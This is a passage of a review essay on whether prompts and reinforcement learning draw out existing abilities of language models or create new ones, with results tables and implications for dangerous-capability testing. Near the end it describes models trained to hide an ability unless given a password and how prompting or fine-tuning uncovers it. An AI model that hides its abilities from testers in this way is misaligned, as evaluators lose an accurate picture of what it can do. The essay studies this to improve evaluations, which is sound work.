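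Yue and colleagues had made this argument on a larger scale in 2025. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both the same prompt, with no solved examples. With one attempt per question, the trained models scored higher. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every maths benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

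Both results can hold at once. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers its chance on a second from 2% to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

In one training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They also checked by hand for lucky guesses on the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote.

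By contrast, a Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of imitation can extend what a model can solve, while the reinforcement learning methods of the time did not. They left open whether longer or better reinforcement learning would.

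Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether a better way of drawing replies from the base model could replace reinforcement learning. If p(y) is the base model's probability for a whole reply y, their method aims to draw replies in proportion to p(y)^α, with α = 4, which makes probable replies even more probable. It generates a draft, picks a random place in it, and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours replies with a higher probability under the base model.

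Sharpening whole replies differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model can start with A, which leads to one possible reply with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three possible replies with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, sharpening token by token compares 0.4² = 0.16 with 0.6² = 0.36 and favours B. Sharpening whole replies compares 0.4² = 0.16 with 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 and favours A. Sharpening whole replies therefore favours a start that leads to one very probable solution over a start that leads to many less probable ones.

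For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results on single replies were:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Lower temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened whole replies | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sharpening the model's probability distribution over whole replies recovered most of the training gain in maths and beat training in code. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, gives two-thirds of the training gain on MATH-500, so ordinary sampling is a weak baseline here. The sharpening method generates almost nine times as many tokens as a normal reply and needs access to the model's token probabilities. Although it isn't a prompt, its results support the view that the base model already contained the solutions.

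Later work has found gains that don't always show up in a total pass@k score. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but as training continued it failed a larger number that the base model had solved, so the total didn't rise. Chance explains some of these changes, because a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Chance is less likely to explain why pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when the updates came only from problems with no successes in eight attempts.

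The length of training may also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to the format of the replies, but finds that longer training also modestly improves reasoning.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new skills comes from tasks that combine old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used artificial rules for transforming strings of letters, which let them control what the model knew beforehand. They report that, through reinforcement learning, a model that knew two rules separately learned to apply one after the other, and they call this a new skill. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*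 used a similar artificial task with fully known pretraining data. The trained model solved new problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tried the idea on ordinary maths problems. It trained models on pairs in which the second problem needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion weights scored 78.4% and 58.5%, respectively. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became better at chains, but not whether the base model could have solved the same chains with hundreds of attempts.

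Learning the parts separately seems to be less effective. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on single skills, and in one case the score on problems about rotating polygons rose nearly 70 points from 13%. The models improved much less on problems that required combining two of the skills, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

Even training on combined problems can fail. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped only if the model had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning. Otherwise the model did not improve, although it could solve each part. The paper notes that this result is in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a model that never completes a chain produces none.

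Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) argue in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that pass@k is too coarse to settle the question. They trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, then sorted the solutions by the structure of the expression. The models solved problems with more numbers than those in training, succeeded with structures they hadn't seen in training, and learned balanced expressions before lopsided ones.

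The two sides have mostly studied different situations. Yue and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks, where the base model had probably read many similar problems. The clearest evidence of new skills comes from artificial tasks that rule this out, or from training problems built to require combinations of skills. Short reinforcement learning on familiar maths may mostly make existing solutions reliable, as a cue can, while suitable problems and longer training may produce new skills. Nearly all of this work uses models with at most about 30 billion weights, so it provides little direct evidence about the much longer training behind commercial reasoning models.

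### Prompts that another model writes

The cue search tries only openings of one or two tokens. Other methods, of which *GEPA* (2025) is the best known, have a language model write and revise whole instructions. GEPA runs a prompt on a few problems, then has a language model read the attempts and their results, describe what went wrong, and propose a revised prompt. It tests the revisions, keeps promising ones, and repeats the cycle.

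The paper argues that a written diagnosis carries more information than the single number that reinforcement learning gets for each attempt. On six tasks, the revised prompts beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the trials. The reinforcement learning runs used 24,000 trials, fewer than Wang and colleagues' runs needed to match a two-token cue, so a longer run might have narrowed or closed the gap.

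Wang and colleagues adapted the method to generate openings for the model's reply, using up to 5,000 graded trials. For Olmo, it produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully." For Qwen, it produced a 64-token passage about understanding the problem, structuring each step and checking the result.

| Opening | Olmo, MATH-500 | Olmo, AIME 2024 | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
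| None | 42.2 | 12.0 | 72.2 | 10.1 |
| Written by GEPA | 67.0 | 9.3 | 79.3 | 21.0 |
| Two-token cue | 77.9 | 23.3 | 86.6 | 30.0 |

The two-token cues did better even though the search for them used no answer key. The comparison used one run per model, and GEPA was designed to write instructions, so this isn't a fair test of GEPA in general. The result is consistent with the finding that a sensible-sounding instruction can be less effective for a base model than a word that appears alongside reasoning in the model's training text.

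GEPA needs problems with known answers, or some other way to grade attempts, so finding its prompts isn't cheap in the sense used here. Using them afterwards takes little extra compute, apart from processing a longer prompt with every question.

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the prompt writer, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights. The writer reads ten graded attempts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and writes one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b with that prompt on the same ten questions.

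The table shows the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b with prompts from different writers on logic puzzles (Enigmata), hard reasoning questions (BBEH) and block-stacking plans (PlanBench).

| Prompt writer | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 9B, trained | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
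| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 |

On the first two benchmarks, the trained 9-billion-parameter model wrote better prompts than both GEPA and much stronger models. On PlanBench, Claude Opus 5 did best, and GEPA's prompt scored 50.8%.

These gains are large for a finished model, but the set-up favours them. Singhal and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting and chose benchmarks on which more reasoning helps, because they expect a prompt to work mostly by guiding reasoning. A higher setting might therefore produce some of the same improvement. They also compared prompts only with other prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well gpt-oss-20b would have done with direct training.

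Prompting is no longer a low-compute alternative to training here, because producing the prompts takes a reinforcement learning run of its own. Each prompt writer was trained on 12,800 trial prompts with ten questions per prompt, which required about 128,000 answers from gpt-oss-20b. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate writer for each benchmark on data-centre processors. They call this modest, which is fair compared with training a large model.

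A customer who can reach an assistant only through its developer's interface can't run reinforcement learning on the assistant's weights, but can train a smaller model to write prompts for it. Models trained to write prompts also improved models up to six times larger than gpt-oss-20b and models from other companies.

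## Does a gain from prompting show that the capability was already there?

A gain from prompting is good evidence of an existing capability if the prompt is short, the same for every question, and written without knowledge of the answers. It is no evidence if the prompt contains the key idea of each solution. Many real prompts fall between these cases, and judging them requires more experiments and a definition of what it means for a model to have a capability.

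### Where the argument can fail

The argument has three steps:

1. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged.
2. With the prompt, the model scores higher.
3. So the model already had the capability that the higher score measures.

The first step is true by definition, and anyone can check the second by running the test. The third holds only if the weights alone account for what the model does. But a reply depends on both the weights and the prompt, and the prompt may contribute the essential part. Installing a chess program doesn't change a computer's processor, yet few people would say that the processor could already play chess.

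In theory, a language model can work the same way. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a single Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program, written as a list of simple instructions such as "write 1", "move left" or "jump to another instruction if this cell is 0". The network carries out the instructions one by one and writes down each step. It can't have memorised the results, because it has a finite number of weights and there are infinitely many functions to compute.

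If a prompt makes this network factor large numbers, the method for factoring is in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues constructed the network's weights instead of training them, so their proof doesn't show how far ordinary models can be programmed this way. But it is enough to show that the third step doesn't follow from the first two, which establish only that the model can give the better answers when it has this prompt.

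### Four other explanations for a higher score

The prompt may have supplied part of the solution. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 90 problems from the AIME contest with different prompts. They wrote a hint for each problem by condensing the worked answer to about a tenth of its length, keeping the main idea and leaving out key steps. The table shows how many problems each model solved in one attempt.

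| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| "Please provide a strict proof step by step" | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

One problem has three equations with logarithms, and its hint says to call the logarithms a, b and c and solve the resulting linear system. With hints like this, Qwen-14B solved almost four times as many problems on the same weights. That shows it can carry out a method, but not that it could have found one. (Yu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It is odd that the step-by-step prompt left every score exactly the same, since sampled answers usually vary a little.)

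The control for this is to give each problem a hint written for a different one. If the gain disappears, it came from the hints' problem-specific content. The last row of the table is a partial version of this test. Every model did worse when it had to find the right hint among 90, and in one example the model used a method meant for another problem and got the answer wrong.

A prompt that stays the same for every question can supply far less information. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry at most 33 bits, and an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes about 10. The two-token cues that matched reinforcement learning in small models could therefore have supplied at most three answers.

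A second possibility is that the prompt led the model to use more computation per question. Leviathan and colleagues controlled for this with prompt repetition, and Wang and colleagues with their cues, by giving the plain prompt the same amount of computation. In both cases, the extra length didn't explain the gain.

A prompt may also raise a score by fixing the format of the answer or the way a program scored it. Developmental psychologists face a similar problem with children, who may fail a test because they don't understand what to do. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found the same effect in language models on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgements of grammar. More demanding tests gave lower scores, and the difference was largest in models with fewer weights and less training data. To check whether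 format or scoring explains a gain, researchers can rescore the same replies with a more lenient rule, or ask the model separately for its final answer.

Finally, the baseline may have been weak. A badly worded plain prompt makes any alternative look good, and so does an instruction that stops the model from reasoning when it otherwise would. Researchers can control for this by trying several plain prompts and reporting both the requested and the forced baseline.

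If the prompt supplied the solution, the gain doesn't show that the capability was already there. If the prompt gave the model more computation, the model has the capability only when it gets that computation. A problem with the format or the baseline doesn't count against an existing capability. The model may have been able to do the task all along and the plain score was too low, in which case it would be wrong to credit the prompt with an improvement.

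### What a model can reach in practice

"Already there" also needs a definition. A language model assigns a nonzero probability to almost every string of tokens, including a correct proof of any theorem. If a nonzero probability were enough, every model would already have nearly every capability.

Li and Liu therefore define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, given limited budgets for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within this set more likely. Capability creation brings new behaviours into it. They developed the idea for post-training, where they distinguish four regimes:

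| Regime | The behaviour before training | What brings it out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common | Examples or preferences that make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Rare in one attempt, but present among many | A reward for the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Dependent on a series of unlikely steps | Search, feedback on partial solutions, or tools |
| Unsupported | Effectively absent | New information, such as further pretraining |

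Tail reweighting elicits a capability the model already has, but Li and Liu warn that it can raise a benchmark score so much that it is easy to mistake for creating a new one.

Crossing a barrier is different from making a rare success common. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. The model then produces a complete proof about once in ten billion attempts. If a checker confirms each step before the model goes on, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or 100 in all, so the search brings the proof within reach without changing the weights.

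### A worked example

For reinforcement learning, Li and Liu start from a common objective. Training looks for a new distribution of replies, q, that earns a high average reward R without moving too far from the base model's distribution, p₀. A constant β sets the penalty for moving away. The best solution is

q*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its reward, so a reply with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward.

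Take a behaviour with a probability of 0.02. Its chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

so it is within reach of anyone who can draw 100 samples. Now suppose it earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β = 0.2. The factor for the rewarded behaviour is exp(1/0.2) = exp(5) ≈ 148, and its new probability is

(0.02 × 148) / (0.02 × 148 + 0.98) ≈ 75%

Under Li and Liu's definition, a rise from 2% to 75% is elicitation, because the behaviour already appeared among 100 samples, even though the rise would look like a new skill on a benchmark.

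The size of the jump depends strongly on β. The same behaviour would reach only 13% at β = 0.5 but 99.8% at β = 0.1. A small change in the training set-up can therefore make a capability seem to appear suddenly.

A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion has a one in ten million chance of appearing in 100 samples. The same reward raises its probability only to about 150 in a billion. In theory, a much smaller β of 0.04 would raise it to 99%, but training can reward only the replies that the model produces. Even in 51,000 replies, about as many as Olmo's training needed to match the cue, the behaviour would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing at all.

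A prompt changes the input x instead of reweighting the replies, but the same test applies. Researchers can sample the model many times without the prompt and see whether it ever solves the problems it solves with the prompt. Olmo passes this test, since it solved nearly all the MATH-500 problems within 16 attempts without its cue. But Qwen-14B solved 21 of the 90 AIME problems in ten attempts without hints, compared with 72 in a single attempt with them. Ten attempts is a small number, but they recovered almost none of the gain from the hints.

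Failing the test doesn't prove that a behaviour is out of reach, because a different prompt may make it likely. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short prompts and found that four tokens or fewer could make some of a model's least likely next tokens the most likely. Similarly, in the Olmo model that Wang and colleagues retrained with "chicken" in place of "okay", the probability of writing "Okay" after a blank line fell from 0.15 to about one in two million, but the word still worked as a cue.

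Bhargava and colleagues' result needs careful interpretation, though, because they chose the target token first and then searched for a prompt that produced it. This method could make a model name a book's correct author even if the model had never encountered the book.

### Does "accessible" depend on who is asking?

One objection is that the boundary between eliciting a capability and creating it depends on how many samples someone can draw. A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples and is almost certain to appear in 10,000. A person with a chat window might therefore be unable to produce a behaviour that a company with a data centre could. Whether training on that behaviour counts as elicitation or creation would then depend on who had tried to produce it first.

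Li and Liu accept this. They describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single correct way to estimate it, and say that it depends on the base model, the sampling method, the way of judging success and the available compute. They therefore argue that a claim about capability should name the mechanism behind a gain as well as its size.

The objection is largely right, but the definition is still useful. In the worked example, no realistic budget would change the verdict on either behaviour, since it would take about 700 million samples to have an even chance of seeing the rarer one. In cases closer to the boundary, two people who disagree about whether a capability was "already there" may have different budgets in mind, and stating the budget would settle that disagreement.

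### Written steps, solved examples and long searches

Suppose a model can solve a problem only after writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The model writes those tokens itself and receives nothing from outside, so it has the capability for a user who allows that much text. It may still be unable to solve the problem immediately, so the accurate claim is that it can solve the problem in 1,000 tokens. Even Qiu and colleagues' universal network needs written steps, because without them a Transformer can't reliably tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

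A solved example is harder to classify, because it can either show the model which task to do or teach it something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. One example shows which kind of response the questioner wants. If a model is choosing among 1,024 equally likely ways of responding, a single well-chosen example can rule out all but one, which the model must already have been capable of.

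Donoway and colleagues propose to separate eliciting from teaching by measuring how much a model has to learn from its training data. They work with fine-tuning, where the model sees n examples in turn. Before training on each one, it predicts the answer, and its loss is the number of bits by which the right answer surprises it. The excess description length is

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

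Suppose two models start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and finish with 0.1 after 100 examples. One drops to 0.1 after a single example, so its EDL is 2.9 bits. The other stays at 3 bits for 50 examples and then drops to 0.1, so its EDL is 50 × 2.9 = 145 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the difference in EDL suggests that the first model already had the skill and the second had to learn it.

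Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well, and that one example is sometimes enough. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. These experiments don't measure prompts directly, but they support the rule that the less information a prompt supplies, the more of the capability must already have been in the model.

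The rule helps with prompts that take thousands of trials to find. Picking the best of N fixed candidates adds at most log₂ N bits, or about 12 bits for 5,000 candidates, which is too little to contain much mathematics. But if a stronger model writes the prompts, as it can in GEPA, it may put its own knowledge into the text, and then the number of trials is a poor measure of how much information the prompt contains.

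A prompt found by search may also work only on the questions used in the search. Yu and colleagues show that its success is guaranteed to carry over to new questions only if the search used many questions relative to the prompt's length in tokens. Otherwise, in the worst case, a prompt could succeed on every question in the search and fail on nearly all others. Researchers can check for this by testing the prompt on questions not used in the search.

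In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tuned a soft prompt to make a small, untrained Transformer with random weights predict coin flips. A soft prompt is a list of numbers fed straight into the network in place of tokens. With six tuned vectors, or 768 numbers, the network's predictions were close to the best possible for sequences of up to 50 flips. The network had learned nothing beforehand and its weights never changed, so the skill must have come largely from tuning the prompt. Prompts made of ordinary tokens had no such effect on an untrained network.

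### What a prompt cannot do

Genewein and colleagues also found tasks that prompts can't adapt a model to. They trained networks on flips of coins with every possible bias, and each network learned to estimate the bias from the flips it had seen. A prompt can adapt such a network to a particular coin. After six flips with one head, for instance, an ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 25%.

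No prompt could make the network expect one of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Flips that favour one coin count against the other, and an even mixture of heads and tails suggests a fair coin rather than either of the two. Even soft prompts did not produce the best possible predictions, but training the weights did. In theory, a prompt also can't teach a model a basic task that is substantially unlike anything in its training data, though Genewein and colleagues note that such tasks are hard to identify for a large commercial model.

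Yu and colleagues prove several limits on what prompts made of ordinary text can do, the simplest of which comes from counting. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts and 10¹⁰⁰ twenty-token answers. For a given question, each prompt can make at most one answer more likely than not, so most answers have no ten-token prompt that reliably produces them. But nearly all of those answers are gibberish, so the limit doesn't rule out much that anyone would want.

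They also prove that a short prompt hardly changes the model's average error per token on a long answer. On the AIME problems, the step-by-step instruction usually moved the first mistake later in the solution but didn't increase the number of correct answers.

The theorem is consistent with the success of two-token cues on replies thousands of tokens long, because it limits how much a prompt can help a model reproduce one particular text, and a maths problem usually has many acceptable solutions. Olmo's cue has a probability of 0.14 without help, so supplying it lowers the total error on a reply that begins this way by −ln 0.14 ≈ 2, or about 0.0003 per token over 6,700 tokens. The average error barely changes, but the model continues differently after the cue and solves far more problems.

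Yu and colleagues prove that if a prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives nearly the same reply to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. How long the prompt must be depends on the model, and the proof gives no practical figure. They also show that no model of the kind they study can solve every possible task through prompting alone. They see no conflict with the result from Qiu and colleagues, who use a specially constructed network.

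### Which results are good evidence?

The strongest evidence that a capability was already there comes from prompts that add almost nothing. Repeating a question gives the model no new information and involves no search, so if the gain remains after the controls, the model could already solve those problems with a second reading. A short fixed cue is nearly as strong evidence if it works on new questions and the model sometimes solves the same problems without it. Olmo's cue meets both conditions. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew from the start that the capability was there. They then used these models to evaluate methods of eliciting capabilities.

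The gain from adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt is also strong evidence that the model could already solve the problems if it wrote out steps before answering. It doesn't show that the model could have answered correctly without those steps.

Gains from solved examples and long optimised prompts are weaker evidence that the capability was already there, since these prompts may teach the model something new as well as draw out what it can already do. The evidence is stronger if one example works about as well as many, or if the model sometimes succeeds without the prompt. Gains from a prompt written by a stronger model call for particular caution, because they may partly come from that model's knowledge.

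When a model solves a problem with a hint for that problem or a document that contains the answer, its success doesn't show that it could have solved the problem unaided. The same is true of a gain from a prompt that researchers have tested only on the questions they used to find it. Such results can still show what a person could get the model to do with the same help.

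## What do prompting gains mean for tests of what a deployed model can do?

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a prompt or set-up that gets better answers from the same weights. For example, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in the test's standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a tester who tries many prompts on the same questions can also report a score that is too high.

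### Why a score is a lower bound

Write s(x) for a model's true success rate on some kind of task when it gets prompt x. A tester who tries n prompts can do no better than the best of them, so

max { s(x₁), …, s(xₙ) } ≤ max s(x)

where the right-hand side covers every prompt that anyone could write, apart from those that supply the solutions. The two sides are equal only if the tester happened to try the best prompt, and nobody can check them all. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, while a failure may only mean that the prompt was poor.

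Sometimes the lower bound is too low to be useful. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, scored 7.9% on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode on. On 93% of the problems, it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. After GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the model's weights, the score rose to 48.1%. The unedited model scores 44–52% with its reasoning mode off, which is its default setting, so the rise does not show a sixfold gain in mathematical ability.

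People can also discover better prompts long after a model's release. Hofstätter and colleagues note that this has happened in many cases. The gains from repeating a maths problem in the prompt became known only after Anthropic had withdrawn the first models to show them. Outsiders can find such prompts without the $30–90 million that Davidson and colleagues give as the computing cost of training GPT-4. Monitoring large training runs would not alert a government to a new way of using an existing model.

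### Leaving a safety buffer

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities with the best available prompts and tools, and leave a safety buffer for later improvements. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of tasks, and expects later prompts and tools to raise its score by as much as 20 percentage points. The developer should then introduce protective measures, such as restricting access, once the measured score reaches 30%.

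Anthropic's 2023 policy set a low pass mark as a buffer. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. A model that succeeds 15% of the time on 12 out of 20 tasks and never on the other eight has an average success rate of only 9%, but it passes 60% of the tasks and so reaches the threshold. If passing a task required success half of the time, the same model would pass none. Under that rule, a later prompt that raised its success rate on the 12 tasks to 60% would carry it past the threshold without warning.

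A low pass mark works only if the tester makes enough attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a tester who stopped there would record no ability. With 30 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 4%.

Davidson and colleagues point out that developers may need less of a buffer if they monitor how customers use a model and can stop dangerous uses. Monitoring doesn't help once the weights are public or stolen. Eli and Joel, whose work contributed to risk assessments by SaferAI, were thinking of these cases when they tried to forecast how fast such gains accumulate. They started from the methods that Davidson and colleagues had surveyed and looked for a trend over time in the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would improve a score as much as the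 method does.

Eli and Joel reached only very rough rates and concluded that the data were insufficient. Davidson and colleagues had used a single paper for each method, and there was little evidence on how well the methods combine. If two methods are each worth a fivefold increase in compute, together they could be worth a 25-fold increase if the gains multiply, or barely more than fivefold if both correct the same mistakes. Eli and Joel also wanted experiments on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities, because average gains on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to gains on dangerous ones.

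### How much METR could add to GPT-4

METR had run a roughly similar experiment in March 2024. It tested GPT-4 as an agent, using a program called a scaffold that repeatedly prompted the model for its next action, carried out the action and returned the result. The 195 tasks included repairing faulty servers, building a simple website and answering difficult questions using the web. The margins in the table are 95% intervals.

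| Model and scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training (June 2023), basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

METR estimated that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR's best scaffold gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work on the scaffold added eight points, which was not statistically significant, and that work involved much more than prompting. The best scaffold had extra tools, and at each step it generated eight possible actions and took the one rated highest by a separate model trained on 8,947 human ratings.

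METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well. But the margins of error allow for anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points, and METR expected that substantial improvements were still possible. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and left many obvious techniques untried. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so some of the 26 points may reflect a weak baseline. A two-token cue has since produced very large gains in small base models.

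A poor scaffold can lower a model's performance by more than a good one raises it. Two popular agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. All of this evidence predates reasoning models. METR is still studying how the choice of scaffold affects its time-horizon measurements, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

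### One model, 70% or 100%

A buffer based on METR's eight points would have been far too small for ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with what the foundation calls a provider adapter.

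The foundation has published more detail about the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores in percent for games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

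In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward notes it writes, but not its private reasoning. The adapter keeps that reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the history when it grows long.

In July 2026, OpenAI found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two settings enabled (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

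More computation alone would probably not have closed the gap between the standard set-up and the adapter for GPT-6 Astra. At maximum effort, the standard run already cost more than the run with the adapter ($26,098 versus $17,332). A tester would also draw different conclusions about reasoning effort from the two set-ups. Effort hardly affects the score with the adapter, but in the standard set-up the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort.

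This 36-point gain at maximum effort comes from an adapter that changes what the model receives before every action. Part of that input is reasoning the user can't see. An ordinary prompting gain comes from text that a user can write, whereas the adapter depends on software and on features that only the developer can provide. Still, the weights are the same in both set-ups, and the adapter contains no information about the games beyond the model's own reasoning and what happened earlier in play. The higher score is good evidence that the model can solve these games when its earlier reasoning is preserved, much as a gain from chain of thought shows what a model can do when it writes out steps.

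OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed about which settings a test should use. OpenAI recommends the settings in its own products because they match how people use the models. The foundation replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that identical settings make comparisons between models fair. Identical settings are better for ranking models, but finding out what a model could do for a capable user also requires testing it with the developer's best settings. The foundation now reports both scores with separate labels.

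Comparing scores from different set-ups is misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard set-up, so comparing that with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in the other set-up suggests a rise of 92 points. When both models used the same set-up, the rise was 55 points. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the effect of the set-up, because more than half of the difference remains when the set-up stays the same.

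### Abilities that prompts may not reveal

A better prompt or set-up helps a model that is trying to do the task. Testers also worry about models that have an ability but don't show it, for example because a developer trained them to fail a particular test. Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability, and their results give some idea of how well different methods work on such models.

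Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked for the models that the researchers had made hardest to unlock. A low score after extensive prompting is therefore weaker evidence that an ability is missing than a low score after fine-tuning, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it. The experiment doesn't show how often prompting would fail on an ordinary commercial model.

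Testing a model by fine-tuning it is also difficult, because enough fine-tuning can teach the model a new skill. Outside testers often can't fine-tune a commercial model at all, or can do so only through the developer's service, as METR did with GPT-4.

### When a search overstates ability

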